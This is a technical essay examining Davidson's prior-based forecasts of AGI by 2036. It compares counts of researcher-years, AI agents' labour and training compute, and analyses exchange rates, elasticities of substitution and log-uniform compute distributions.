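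The bottom row uses 8.6%, the upper end of the growth rates that Bloom and colleagues found for individual fields. Davidson's appendix mistakenly prints these results under the heading 4.3%. With this baseline the central estimate is 5.1%, which removes most of the gain from counting researchers. Davidson acknowledges that one could argue for a baseline above 4.3%, because a few large, slow fields can hold down the national average while most small fields grow faster. The right baseline is the growth rate of the fields behind the 25% judgement, which he did not measure. Someone who chose 25% with a rapidly growing field in mind would count that growth twice by raising the estimate for it.

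The conversion also assumes that φ is the same in AI as in other fields. Suppose φ is 0.5 in a typical field but 0 in AI, so that AI researchers get less help from earlier discoveries. Each 1% increase in AI research would then produce half as many 1% increases in technology, and the forecast would fall from 8% to 5%. If φ were 0.75 in AI, the forecast would rise to about 11%. Davidson can therefore ignore φ when he works within one field, but not when he compares two fields.

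Changing the date from which failures count matters more when counting researcher-years than calendar years, because there are more failures to discard. Starting in 2000 raises the central estimate from 8% to 10% and the high estimate from 15% to 25%. Using half a virtual success instead of one lowers the central estimate to 5.8% and the high one to 8.8%. Davidson treats the two changes as roughly cancelling. Two further choices have little effect. If the field had done only ten researcher-years of work by 1956, instead of the hundred or so that steady growth implies, the central estimate would be about 7%. If growth had been 11% until 2020 and 16% afterwards, the result would be 9.7%, the same as with 16% growth throughout, because the faster growth takes years to show up in the total, which makes up for the smaller number of past failures.

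A more practical reason to avoid this conversion on the absolute scale is that the forecast depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. Suppose a forecaster still gives AGI a 25% chance within a century and counts every researcher-year as one trial. If that century has 4.3% annual growth and AI then grows by 11% a year, the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 78%. If the forecaster assumes 11% growth throughout the century, the chance is about 3%, which is lower than on the calendar count. At 11% growth, most of the century's research happens in its last two decades, so almost none of the 25% falls before 2036. On the proportional scale, the same change moves the forecast only between 8% and 4.2%. The 81% ceiling is therefore a poor guide to what an absolute count would forecast, which could be almost anything below it.

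### Who counts as a researcher?

Davidson found no dataset that directly records growth in the number of AI researchers, so he compares several substitutes. Attendance at the largest AI conferences grew by 21% a year between 2011 and 2018. According to the OECD, AI publications grew by 9% a year from 1980 to 2019, but by only 3% a year over the last ten years. If ten people worked on AI in 1956, the 22,400 published researchers in 2019 imply growth of 13% a year, and Tencent's 2017 estimate of 200,000 researchers implies 17%. The table's range of 3% to 21% comes from sources like these.

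Newer counts point to slower growth in papers. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), English-language AI publications rose from about 102,000 in 2013 to 258,000 in 2024, or 8.8% a year, and by only 6.3% in the last year. If growth had been 8.8% throughout, Davidson's method would give a probability of about 7% for AGI by 2036. The same report counts about 523,000 AI authors and inventors in 21 countries, excluding China. Starting from ten people in 1956, that implies growth of about 17% a year, but this count also includes people who produce datasets and models, and is much broader than a count of researchers with published papers.

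Paper counts also measure research poorly because the companies that build the most capable systems publish only a small part of their work. Stanford HAI attributes 11.5% of AI publications in 2024 to industry. Of the 100 most-cited AI papers, industry produced 19 in 2022 and six in 2024, while its share of notable new models kept growing. If a growing share of research happens inside companies that publish little, counting papers underestimates the growth in research.

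Conference attendance can mislead in the other direction. The 16 conferences that Stanford HAI tracks had about 101,000 attendees in 2025, but many of them now let people take part online, which makes it easier to attend and harder to measure attendance.

Company staff numbers have grown much faster than either. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, an essay on whether investment in AI can keep growing, estimates that the workforce grows 2-fold a year at OpenAI, 2.4-fold at Anthropic and 1.4-fold at Google DeepMind. These estimates cover employees of every kind. Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors* describes OpenAI's plan to grow from about 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of 2026, with the new staff spread over engineering, research, sales and product development. Epoch AI warns that its staff counts are not directly comparable, since many OpenAI employees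 have support roles whose counterparts at Google may not count as AI staff.

If the whole field had begun growing at DeepMind's 40% a year in 2020, Davidson's central settings would give about an 18% chance of AGI by 2036, but the field would have grown from 22,400 researchers in 2019 to nearly five million by then. A few companies can grow this fast for some years by hiring from universities and other firms, but that doesn't add to the total number of researchers. The true figure probably lies between the paper counts and the staff counts, which leaves a central estimate of 7% to 10% with the 4.3% baseline.

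Davidson points out a problem that even a perfect count would not fix. People join a field partly because it is doing well, so a rapid rise in the number of researchers is evidence that earlier research succeeded. But all three definitions treat researchers only as a cause of progress. The person in isolation since 1956 who hears that the field has grown a thousandfold should also suspect that its research has produced results.

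### When AI agents do some of the research

Davidson expected the number of human researchers to level off by 2100, since 11% growth would otherwise soon turn most of humanity into AI researchers. He adds in a footnote that this assumes AI systems do not increase the number of effective researchers. That assumption no longer holds. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents (AI systems that write and run software on their own) was doubling about every month in October 2026, measured at the prices OpenAI charges developers.

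In Jones's equation, AI agents that make each researcher more productive raise δ, and agents that work as additional researchers raise L. Because the equation multiplies δ by L, both have the same effect on progress. A count of human researchers would not reflect either increase.

Suppose AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, the human workforce keeps growing by 11% a year, and agents multiply annual research by ten from 2027. Without the agents, Davidson's central settings give a 5% chance of AGI in the following ten years. With them, the cumulative total of researcher-years grows about 19-fold instead of almost threefold, and the chance rises to 13%. On the absolute scale, the ceiling for those ten years rises from 65% to 95%. The proportional scale dampens even a tenfold jump in research because it assumes that each doubling of the total is worth no more than the one before.

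Nobody can yet replace that tenfold jump with a reliable number. Spending on agents is a poor measure of researcher-years. If spending doubled every month for a year, it would grow about 4,000-fold, but nobody would expect the year's research to grow that much. Researchers probably give agents the most valuable work first, so later spending buys less. Agents may also write code quickly but do little to speed up the experiments that use it, in which case the remaining human or computing work would limit the pace.

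Counting agents also makes the forecast depend on what AI systems can do. A forecaster can count human researchers without knowing this, but to convert an agent's output into researcher-years, they have to judge how well the agent does research, which is close to judging how far away AGI is. The labour agents supply also depends on how many a company can afford to run, so as their share of the work grows, the number of effective researcher-years increasingly depends on the supply of compute.

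## What changes when training compute is counted?

If research labour comes to depend on the supply of computers, a forecaster can count compute directly. Davidson defines a trial as a 1% rise in the largest amount of compute used to develop a single AI system. This gives his highest central estimate, a 15% chance of AGI by 2036. The switch to compute accounts for little of the increase from the 8% he gets with researcher-years, and most of the increase comes from forecasts of very large spending and from starting the count much later.

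### Scale as the cause of progress

Davidson adapts Jones's equation by putting growth in compute where the number of researchers used to be:

dA/dt = δ (dC/dt) A^φ

A is again the level of AI technology, and C is the compute of the largest training run so far. As before, φ is below 1 and each 1% rise in A has the same chance of producing AGI. The solution has the same form, so every 1% rise in C raises A by a fixed percentage, whether C is 10⁶ FLOP or 10²³ FLOP.

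In this equation, technology improves only when somebody sets a new record for training compute. Training a better system on less compute does not count as a trial, and neither do the many experiments that come before a large run. Davidson cites Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* and OpenAI's research on scaling laws to support the idea that scale drives progress, which he treats as a hypothesis worth exploring.

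He would have preferred to count all the compute ever used in AI research, including experiments, but that total is harder to measure and forecast, so he used the largest training run instead. The two measures give the same number of trials per year only if they grow at the same rate. Over the past decade, training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, according to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), so the largest run probably gives more trials per year than the total would.

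An earlier draft of Davidson's report defined a trial as a 1% fall in the price of compute. He dropped this definition because it ignores growth in spending, which matters a great deal in the calculation below.

The choice between absolute and proportional steps matters even more for compute than for researcher-years. Davidson's lower forecast has the largest training run growing about 2,000-fold between 2020 and 2036. If every FLOP were a trial, more than 99.9% of the trials up to 2036 would come after 2020, so the failures before 2020 would put almost no limit on the forecast. If each trial were instead a fixed percentage increase in compute, the same growth would account for only about 16% of the trials.

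A count of 1% increases in training compute cannot start at zero, because there are infinitely many such increases between zero and any positive amount. Davidson starts with the compute that $1 bought in 1956, several hundred thousand FLOP, and assumes that this was not enough for AGI.

### The exchange rate between research and compute

A forecaster still needs a first-trial probability, and nobody has a list of past technologies sorted by the compute they required. Davidson instead converts the researcher-year estimate using an exchange rate, X. One doubling of total researcher-years has the same chance of producing AGI as X doublings of the largest training run. A high X means that doubling research is much more likely to produce AGI than doubling compute.

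Davidson takes his value for X from the OpenAI study of ImageNet mentioned earlier. Total researcher-years roughly doubled while the compute needed for a fixed score halved about 5.5 times, which he rounds to 5. He thinks this value may be too low, because researchers also do things that a fixed benchmark doesn't measure, such as inventing new architectures.

The person isolated since 1956 is not supposed to know anything about how AI systems work, and the ImageNet result is that kind of knowledge. Davidson admits that the method is "not strictly allowed from the perspective of this project". He defends it as a rough guide to the relative importance of two inputs, not a direct forecast of AGI.

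Economists have since measured the same ratio, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research, to study whether AI systems could set off a software intelligence explosion. This is a self-sustaining acceleration in which AI improves AI software without any additional hardware. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates the ratio at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52, and lists other published central estimates between 0.8 and 4. All of these estimates are below Davidson's 5, although Tadepalli mostly measures the compute needed to run a model, and Davidson's figure concerns training.

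Much of the gap comes from who counts as a researcher. Tadepalli divides growth in efficiency by growth in staff at leading AI companies, where staff numbers have more than doubled each year. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates that the training efficiency of language models improves about threefold a year. Dividing that by its figure for growth in OpenAI's staff gives an X of about 1.3, but dividing it by Davidson's 11% growth for the whole field gives about 10. Ho and Whitfill warn that company data leave out the academic research that companies rely on, and that including it would probably raise the ratio. Uncertainty about the number of researchers therefore still affects the compute count, through the value of X.

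### From 1956 to 2036

With X in hand, the calculation has three parts.

The starting judgement is still 1/300, which gives even odds of AGI within 299 years of typical research. At the typical growth rate of 4.3% a year, total researcher-years double about 18 times in 299 years. With X = 5, those doublings are equivalent to about 91 doublings of compute, or 27.3 orders of magnitude. The forecaster therefore expects AGI to need about 10³³ FLOP, counting up from the compute that $1 bought in 1956.

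The number of failed trials depends on how much the compute used in the largest training run has grown. Between 1956 and 2020, the price of compute fell by 11 orders of magnitude, and spending on the largest run rose by another 6.7, from $1 to the roughly $4.6 million that GPT-3 cost. Together, these changes increased the compute used in the largest run by about 17.7 orders of magnitude.

Finally, Davidson estimates how much training compute could still grow by 2036. Following a projection in Cotra's draft, he expects the price of compute to fall by two more orders of magnitude. His conservative case for spending is $100 million, which adds 1.3 orders, for a total of 3.3. His aggressive case is $100 billion, which adds 4.3, for a total of 6.3. He calls the first case conservative because spending on the largest runs had grown more than tenfold every two years between 2012 and 2018.

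The working formula from the calendar count applies unchanged, with orders of magnitude in place of years:

3.3/(27.3 + 17.7 + 3.3) ≈ 7%

6.3/(27.3 + 17.7 + 6.3) ≈ 12%

Davidson's tables give 7.0% and 13%. The table below shows his results for other inputs, with the conservative case before the slash and the aggressive case after it. (His published table for the aggressive case carries the heading "$100 million", but its figures fit $100 billion.)

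| First-trial probability (one-year trials) | X = 1 | X = 5 | X = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 15% / 25% | 11% / 20% | 8.7% / 15% |
| 1/300 | 13% / 22% | 7.0% / 13% | 4.4% / 8.1% |
| 1/1000 | 8.6% / 15% | 3.0% / 5.5% | 1.6% / 3.1% |
| 1/3000 | 4.4% / 8.1% | 1.1% / 2.1% | 0.58% / 1.1% |

Whatever the first-trial probability, these forecasts cannot exceed 3.3/21, or 16%, in the conservative case, or 6.3/24, or 26%, in the aggressive one. Both limits are close to the 20% limit from counting calendar time. Compute grew enormously before 2020 as well as after it, so counting it adds past failures in nearly the same proportion as future trials.

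In the central conservative case, counting compute gives a slightly lower forecast than counting researcher-years, 7% against 8%. At X = 5, the growth in compute up to 2036 is worth about 37 years of research in a typical field, against about 40 for the growth in AI researchers. The compute count also includes more such years of past failure, 193 against 159. Counting compute therefore raises the forecast only for someone who expects very large budgets or thinks X is well below 5. X matters most for a sceptic. At a first-trial probability of 1/3000, the calendar count gives 0.52%, while the compute count gives 8.1% if X is 1 and spending is aggressive.

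Davidson weights the two spending cases equally and arrives at about 10%. He notes that companies would spend $100 billion on one run only if earlier systems had been promising and profitable. Spending that high would probably mean AI research had been going well, so the aggressive case includes some evidence about how close AGI is. The person in isolation would get this evidence from the spending figures without seeing any AI systems.

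The other inputs have less effect. Starting from $10 or $100 instead of $1 raises the results by at most about one or two percentage points. The historical price data are also uncertain. A footnote in Davidson's report gives a price drop of 13.5 orders of magnitude since 1956, not 11. Using the larger figure would add 2.5 orders to the failures but lower the central conservative forecast only from 6.9% to 6.6%.

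### Starting from brains and evolution

As an alternative, Davidson estimates the median compute for AGI from biology. He admits that this departs from the spirit of his report, but includes it because it gives results broadly similar to his other results.

Joseph Carlsmith, a colleague of Davidson's, estimated that matching the brain's performance would take about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At that rate, a brain does about 10²⁴ FLOP in the thirty years (about 10⁹ seconds) during which a person grows up and learns. (Cotra's model uses a much larger figure, 10²⁸, for a similar quantity.) For the computation done over evolution, Davidson uses Cotra's estimate of 10⁴¹ FLOP. He makes two forecasts, one assuming a 50% chance that AGI arrives by the time training compute reaches 10²⁴ FLOP, and the other assuming the same for 10⁴¹.

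The lifetime setting keeps the start in 1956 and gives AGI a 50% chance by the time training compute reaches 10²⁴ FLOP. GPT-3 used 3 × 10²³ FLOP, just short of that level, so a forecaster with this prior would have given AGI almost a 50% chance by 2020 and would have had to revise a great deal when it did not arrive. Davidson gets 8.9% with conservative spending and 16% with aggressive spending.

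The evolution setting starts later. Davidson argues that the first AGI will probably need at least as much computing power as a brain, and that its developers will have to run it for at least two weeks to remove the faults. Two weeks last about 10⁶ seconds, which gives 10²¹ FLOP. On this view AGI had no chance at all before a training run reached that size, so earlier failures say nothing. GPT-3 was only about 2.5 orders of magnitude past the threshold, and the median lies 20 orders past it:

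3.3/(20 + 2.5 + 3.3) ≈ 13%

6.3/(20 + 2.5 + 6.3) ≈ 22%

Evolution used 10¹⁷ times as much compute as a human lifetime, yet the estimate based on evolution gives the higher probability for 2036 because it starts counting later. A forecaster who kept the median of 20 orders of magnitude but counted from 1956 would have 17.7 orders of failure instead of 2.5, and the two results would drop to about 8% and 14%. Before any update, the late-start forecaster gave AGI only about an 11% chance of arriving by 2020, so its absence by then was unsurprising.

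The late start also raises the maximum forecast from 16% to 57% with conservative spending and from 26% to 72% with aggressive spending. The forecast then depends almost entirely on the starting judgement. Combining the late start with the lifetime median, which lies only three orders of magnitude above the threshold, would have given a probability between 30% and 50% for AGI by 2036. Davidson rejects this combination because it puts half of the probability into a narrow gap between two speculative estimates.

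An early start has a worse defect, because every failed trial adds one trial to the median remaining wait. A forecaster who began by expecting AGI at 10²⁴ FLOP, and had seen nothing by 3 × 10²³, would now have to expect it at roughly 10⁵⁹ FLOP, about 35 orders of magnitude above the original estimate. This happens because the model treats a rise from 10⁶ to 10⁷ FLOP, in a machine weaker than a pocket calculator, as just as informative as a rise from 10²² to 10²³. Anyone who believes the lifetime estimate has good reason to discount the early decades, but the 8.9% and 16% figures depend on counting them in full.

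Davidson's 15% is an equal average of four methods, each of which gives both spending cases equal weight:

| Method | Start of the count | Conservative | Aggressive | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research converted at X = 5 | 1956 | 7.0% | 13% | 11% |
| Lifetime compute | 1956 | 8.9% | 16% | 12% |
| Evolution compute | 10²¹ FLOP | 13% | 22% | 18% |
| Log-uniform between 10²¹ and 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10²¹ FLOP | 15% | 29% | 22% |

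The last row uses a different distribution, which gives every order of magnitude between the two end points the same probability. Both late-start methods give results above the average and both early-start methods give results below it, so a reader who rejects the late start should take about 12% from this table.

The number of virtual successes matters mainly for the early start. Using half a virtual success lowers the 12% estimate to 9.2%. If the late start keeps half the weight, the same change lowers the estimate only from 15% to 14%.

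### Can compute stand in for researchers?

The exchange rate between research and compute, X, is assumed to be the same in 1956, 2020 and 2036. Davidson says in a footnote that this holds only if the elasticity of substitution between the two, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 1. In that case, a doubling of compute is always equivalent to the same number of doublings of research, however much of each there already is. Below 1, the inputs are complements and the scarcer one holds back progress, while above 1 they are substitutes and plenty of one makes up for a lack of the other.

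If the elasticity σ is constant but not 1, X varies with the ratio of compute to researcher-years, C/R:

X is proportional to (C/R)^(1/σ − 1)

In Davidson's conservative case, compute grows about 2,200-fold from 2020 to 2036 and total research grows 5.3-fold, so the ratio rises about 400-fold. An X of 5 in 2020 would then change as follows:

| Elasticity σ | X in 2036 |
|---|---|
| 0.61 | about 230 |
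| 0.83 | about 17 |
| 1 | 5 |
| 2.58 | about 0.13 |

The change over the past is much larger, because compute outgrew research by almost 15 orders of magnitude between 1956 and 2020. At an elasticity of 0.83, X would have been about 0.006 in 1956, when compute was so scarce that an extra researcher could add little. If compute and research are complements, past increases in compute were worth more than future ones, so Davidson's count gives the future too much weight, whereas it gives the future too little if they are substitutes.

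The elasticities in the table all come from recent research on AI. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity directly from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. A company that minimises costs will buy more compute per employee when wages rise relative to the price of compute, and the elasticity measures how strongly it responds. The estimate across 27 company-years was 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. It fell to 1.49 using only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 using a different calculation of the price of compute.

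Another model assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest training run, which become more expensive as models grow. The estimated elasticity in this model is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that adding researchers achieves nothing without also adding large experiments.

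The data are not sufficient to determine which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of full-size experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Davidson raises another objection to that estimate in his 2025 article for Forethought. Because training runs have grown faster than the total supply of compute, the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago. If those experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did.

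In the same article, Davidson revises his assumption. He now thinks an elasticity of 1 is probably a little too high and the likeliest range is about 0.83 to 1. Economists' estimates for labour and capital elsewhere in the economy run from about 0.45 to 0.87, but he discounts them partly because of the speed limits they imply. If the elasticity is below 1 and compute stays fixed, even unlimited research labour can speed up progress only up to a limit. With equal weights on the two inputs, that limit is about 6 times today's pace at an elasticity of 0.71 and 32 times at 0.83. Davidson finds a limit below 10 implausible because researchers with unlimited help could design better experiments, run smaller ones and stop failures early. He concedes that a sceptic could accept the low limit.

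Tadepalli uses 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83, and reports that similar models use 0.5 to 0.67. Those values come largely from estimates for the whole economy, so they are not independent evidence about AI.

Davidson's X concerns the compute that trains the largest system, and none of these studies measures exactly that. Whitfill and Wu study the compute that companies use for experiments, and Tadepalli studies the compute that runs AI systems as researchers. A company can lack compute for experiments and still build a much better model by spending more on the final run. The estimates do show that a constant X is a convenient assumption without firm support, and that it could be wrong in either direction. The error would matter less for the 16 years to 2036 if compute and research grew at similar rates, but their growth rates differ greatly in Davidson's forecast.

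AI agents could reverse the direction of the error. In the table, compute is assumed to grow faster than research. If agents made research labour grow much faster than compute, C/R would fall, and with an elasticity below 1, X would fall too. Compute would again be the scarce input, as it was in 1956, and a forecaster who counted researcher-years, including the agents' work, would expect too much.

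### A unit of labour and compute together

Each of Davidson's counts leaves out an input that the other treats as the cause of progress. The compute count gives no credit for a growing field, even though the definition of X assumes that more research makes AGI likelier. Under possible future work, Davidson suggests a trial that combines the two, a 1% rise in

A = L^α C^(1−α)

where L is labour, C is compute, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. A 1% rise in both inputs completes one trial. A 1% rise in compute alone completes a fraction 1 − α of one. Davidson does not choose a weight and leaves open how to set the first-trial probability.

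An X of 5 implies a weight of 5/6 on labour, since one doubling of research then does as much as five doublings of compute. (A footnote in Davidson's report defines X as the inverse ratio, which contradicts his main text.) Ho and Whitfill's estimates would put the weight on labour at only about a third. They estimate that 59% to 75% of research money goes to compute, and in a competitive market this share should equal compute's weight in producing research. But their weight describes how experiments and staff produce better algorithms, so it leaves out what a larger training run adds directly.

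To see how much the weight matters, suppose that L is total researcher-years growing by 11% a year, and that both inputs grew by 4.3% a year in the fields behind the 1/300 judgement. The chances of AGI by 2036 are then:

| Weight on labour, α | $100 million spending | $100 billion spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (researcher-years only) | 8% | 8% |
| 5/6 (from X = 5) | 10% | 13% |
| 1/3 (from research budgets) | 12% | 20% |
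| 0 (compute only) | 13% | 22% |

The weight changes the forecast by only five percentage points with modest spending, but nearly triples it with spending of $100 billion. The 4.3% for compute is a guess, because most of the technologies on Davidson's list had no comparable input. If laboratory equipment or another form of capital played the same role in those fields and grew faster, every row but the first would fall.

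The combined unit still assumes that enough of one input can always make up for a shortage of the other, because multiplying powers of labour and compute implies an elasticity of substitution of 1. If the true elasticity is near zero, progress depends on whichever input is scarcer, and no fixed α can describe it.

Ho and Whitfill argue that further analysis of existing data would add little and that experiments would be more informative. They propose randomly assigning compute budgets to groups of researchers and comparing how much each group improves its algorithms. Testing whether those improvements still work at the largest scale would take as much compute as a frontier training run, which few organisations can afford.

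## What does a log-uniform distribution over compute assume?

The highest of Davidson's four compute forecasts, 22% for 2036, comes from a log-uniform distribution, which gives every order of magnitude between 10²¹ and 10⁴¹ FLOP the same probability. This method doesn't count trials, so it needs no first-trial probability or virtual successes, but the forecaster has to name the smallest and largest amounts of compute that AGI could require.

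### An equal share for every order of magnitude

Let x be the compute that AGI requires, and suppose that x lies somewhere between a and b. A log-uniform distribution gives x the density

f(x) = 1/(x ln(b/a))

where ln is the natural logarithm. The density is the probability per FLOP, and at 10³⁰ FLOP it is a tenth of what it is at 10²⁹. But the range from 10³⁰ to 10³¹ contains ten times as many FLOP as the range from 10²⁹ to 10³⁰, so both ranges get the same total. Adding up the density from a upwards gives the chance that AGI requires no more than x FLOP:

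F(x) = ln(x/a)/ln(b/a)

Davidson's endpoints are 20 orders of magnitude apart, so each order gets 5% of the probability. The median is 10³¹ FLOP, ten orders from either end. The mean is about 2 × 10³⁹ FLOP, because the largest amounts dominate the average.

SciPy's documentation page *Log-Uniform Distribution* gives the same formulas. It also describes 0.1, 1 and 10 as "all equally likely" when the range runs from 0.1 to 10. This is loose, because the density at 0.1 is a hundred times the density at 10. Ranges are equally likely when they have the same ratio of top to bottom, so 0.1 to 0.2 and 5 to 10 each get 15%.

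The log-uniform distribution has the advantage of keeping its shape when x is multiplied by a constant. If every estimate turned out to be ten times too low, both end points would move up one order of magnitude and the density would have the same form. A uniform distribution over FLOP also keeps its shape, as it did when the cube factory switched from centimetres to millimetres, but it puts 90% of the probability within a factor of ten of the upper end. The log-uniform distribution gives every factor of ten in the range the same probability, which suits a forecaster who has no idea of the order of magnitude and so has no reason to favour the largest one.

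A log-uniform distribution over compute needs both a lower and an upper bound. Its density is proportional to 1/x, and the area under 1/x between a and b is ln(b/a), which grows without limit as a approaches zero or b approaches infinity. Without both bounds, the total probability could not equal 1. A uniform distribution over FLOP needs only an upper bound, since it can start at zero, and a density proportional to 1/x² needs only a lower one. The distance between the log-uniform distribution's bounds sets the probability of each order of magnitude within them, so giving each order 5% assumes that the range spans twenty orders.

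### Davidson's calculation

Davidson considers AGI unlikely before training compute reaches 10²¹ FLOP, the figure for two weeks of debugging, and very likely by 10⁴¹ FLOP, the estimate for evolution. He reserves 20% probability for the possibility that AGI needs more compute than evolution did, which lowers the probability of each order of magnitude in the range from 5% to 4%.

Davidson works through the rest in a footnote. By 2020 the largest training run had passed 2.7 of the 20 orders without producing AGI. Those orders held 10.8% of the probability, and redistributing it over the remaining possibilities raises each remaining order from 4% to about 4.5%. If training compute grows by another 3.3 orders by 2036, the chance of AGI is 3.3 × 4.5%, or 15%. If it grows by 6.3 orders, the chance is 28%, which Davidson's main table gives as 29%. GPT-3 was closer to 2.5 orders past the lower end,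 but using that figure changes the results by less than half a percentage point.

With T orders between the end points, a reserve r, n orders already passed and m still to come, the general formula is:

P = (1 − r)m/(T − (1 − r)n)

Unlike in the beta model, where each failed trial lowers the chance that the next one succeeds, each failed order of magnitude here raises the chance for the next. That chance rises from 4% at the start to 6.7% after ten failed orders and 17% for the last order before evolution's total. Similarly, someone who is fairly sure that a lost key is in one of twenty drawers grows more hopeful about the next drawer with each empty one, though the chance that the key is somewhere else also grows. Davidson's reserve had risen from 20% to 22% by 2020, and if training ever passed 10⁴¹ FLOP without AGI, the reserve would hold all the remaining probability. The model gives no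 forecast beyond that point, because Davidson does not say how the reserve is spread.

### Three scales between the same end points

The same end points give very different forecasts on other scales. The table leaves out the reserve and assumes that nobody had built AGI by 2020. Training runs reach 10²⁷ FLOP by 2036 in the conservative case and 10³⁰ in the aggressive case.

| Probability spread evenly over | Median requirement | Chance of AGI before 2021, as seen at the start | AGI by 2036, conservative | AGI by 2036, aggressive |
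|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP | 5 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP | 5 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 10¹⁴ | 1 in 10¹¹ |
| Orders of magnitude | 10³¹ FLOP | 13.5% | 19% | 36% |
| 1/FLOP | 2 × 10²¹ FLOP | 99.8% | 99.95% | more than 99.9999% |

The reciprocal of the compute needed to train AGI, 1/FLOP, is an ordinary measure of efficiency, like miles per gallon. It gives the number of AGIs that one FLOP would train. Nobody proposes a uniform distribution over this quantity as a forecast of AGI, but a forecaster who used one to express knowing nothing about the compute required would have been almost certain of AGI by 2020.

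On the log scale, the reserve lowers the forecasts by about a fifth, to 15% and 28%. On the FLOP scale, it has almost no effect. On the 1/FLOP scale, a 20% reserve lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from near certainty to 0.8%. A forecaster using this scale expected AGI so early that its absence in 2020 moves more than 99% of the probability to "more than evolution".

### Which end point matters

Without a reserve, the formula becomes m/(T − n). The denominator is the number of orders of magnitude between today's largest training run and the upper end, so the lower end cancels out if training has already passed it. With a reserve, moving the lower end down still matters slightly, because each extra failed order raises the reserve's probability.

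| Lower end (FLOP) | Upper end (FLOP) | Reserve | AGI by 2036, conservative | AGI by 2036, aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 10⁴¹ | 20% | 15% | 28% |
| 10¹⁶ | 10⁴¹ | 20% | 14% | 27% |
| 10⁶ | 10⁴¹ | 20% | 13% | 24% |
| 10²⁶ | 10⁴¹ | 20% | 5.3% | 21% |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁶ | 20% | 21% | 39% |
| 10²¹ | 10⁴⁶ | 20% | 12% | 22% |
| 10²¹ | 10⁴¹ | none | 19% | 36% |
| 10²¹ | 10⁴¹ | 50% | 8.8% | 17% |

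Moving the lower end of the distribution down fifteen orders of magnitude, to roughly the compute a dollar bought in 1956, lowers the forecast by only two to four percentage points. In the beta model, the same change cut the evolution-based forecast from 13% to about 8%. The lower end has a large effect only if it lies above the training runs of 2020, because some of the growth in compute up to 2036 then covers amounts that the distribution assumes are too small.

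The upper end and the reserve affect the forecast more. An upper end of 10³⁶ with no reserve gives 27% in the conservative case and 51% in the aggressive one, while 10⁴⁶ with a 50% reserve gives 7% and 13%. Small corrections to the evolution estimate hardly change the forecast. Even a fivefold cut, to 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, would raise the conservative forecast only from 14.8% to 15.4%. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a forum post, reviews criticisms of that estimate and proposes an alternative based on thermodynamics.

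Better algorithms could matter more than any of these changes. Davidson's calculation keeps the compute requirement fixed, but researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model* cites an estimate that efficiency in computer vision has improved by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. Sixteen years at that rate would be equivalent to 6.4 more orders of magnitude of compute growth, and would raise the two forecasts from 15% and 28% to about 43% and 57%.

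Davidson has a reason to leave this out, since the person in isolation hears nothing about algorithms. But the end points then have to describe how much compute AGI will require with the algorithms that exist when someone builds it. A forecaster who reads them as requirements for 2020 algorithms should use the higher figures.

### The same forecast in calendar years

Suppose that the compute in the largest training run grows exponentially, so that C(t) = C₀e^(gt), and that AGI arrives when C(t) reaches x. The chance that it has arrived by time t is then F(C(t)):

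F(C(t)) = (ln(C₀/a) + gt)/ln(b/a)

If training compute grows exponentially at a steady rate g, its natural log rises by g each year. A log-uniform distribution over compute between a and b therefore gives the same probability, g/ln(b/a), to each year from when training compute reaches a until it reaches b.

In the earlier example, where two forecasters expected AGI within thirty years, an even spread over years gave the first fifteen years 50% of the probability, while an even spread over FLOP gave them 0.1%. Those fifteen years cover three of the six orders of magnitude, so an even spread over orders of magnitude also gives them 50%.

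In Davidson's aggressive case, training compute grows by 6.3 orders of magnitude in 16 years. If that pace continued, training would reach 10⁴¹ FLOP in about 2064, and the forecast would spread 78% of the probability evenly over 2021 to 2064 and leave 22% for later or never. The biology affects the date only by setting the year in which the spread ends, which would be about 2104 at the conservative pace.

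A log-uniform prior over compute gives each year a probability proportional to that year's growth in orders of magnitude, so it differs from a prior spread over dates when growth speeds up or slows down. Davidson assumes that after 2036, spending on the largest run stays constant while the price of compute halves every 2.5 years. Growth in the aggressive case would then drop from 0.39 orders of magnitude a year to 0.12, and the probability of AGI in each year, as seen from 2020, would fall from 1.8% to 0.5%. Training would not reach 10⁴¹ FLOP until about 2127. A prior spread over dates would not change in 2036, so only the compute prior implies that slower growth in training runs would delay AGI.

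### Why the beta model cannot take this shape

Davidson uses a log-uniform distribution because his own model handles upper ends badly. He gives the example of a forecaster who is certain that AGI needs at least 10²⁰ FLOP and 90% confident that it needs no more than 10⁴⁰. If each order of magnitude is a trial and there is one virtual success, the working formula requires

20/(N − 1 + 20) = 0.9

so N − 1 is about 2.2. This is also the median number of orders, so the forecaster now gives AGI an even chance by about 10²² FLOP and a 76% chance by 10²⁷. An opinion about 10⁴⁰ FLOP has turned into a confident forecast of very early success. With 95% confidence instead of 90%, the first order alone gets 49%. A log-uniform distribution that puts 90% between the same end points gives the first order 4.5% and has its median near 10³¹.

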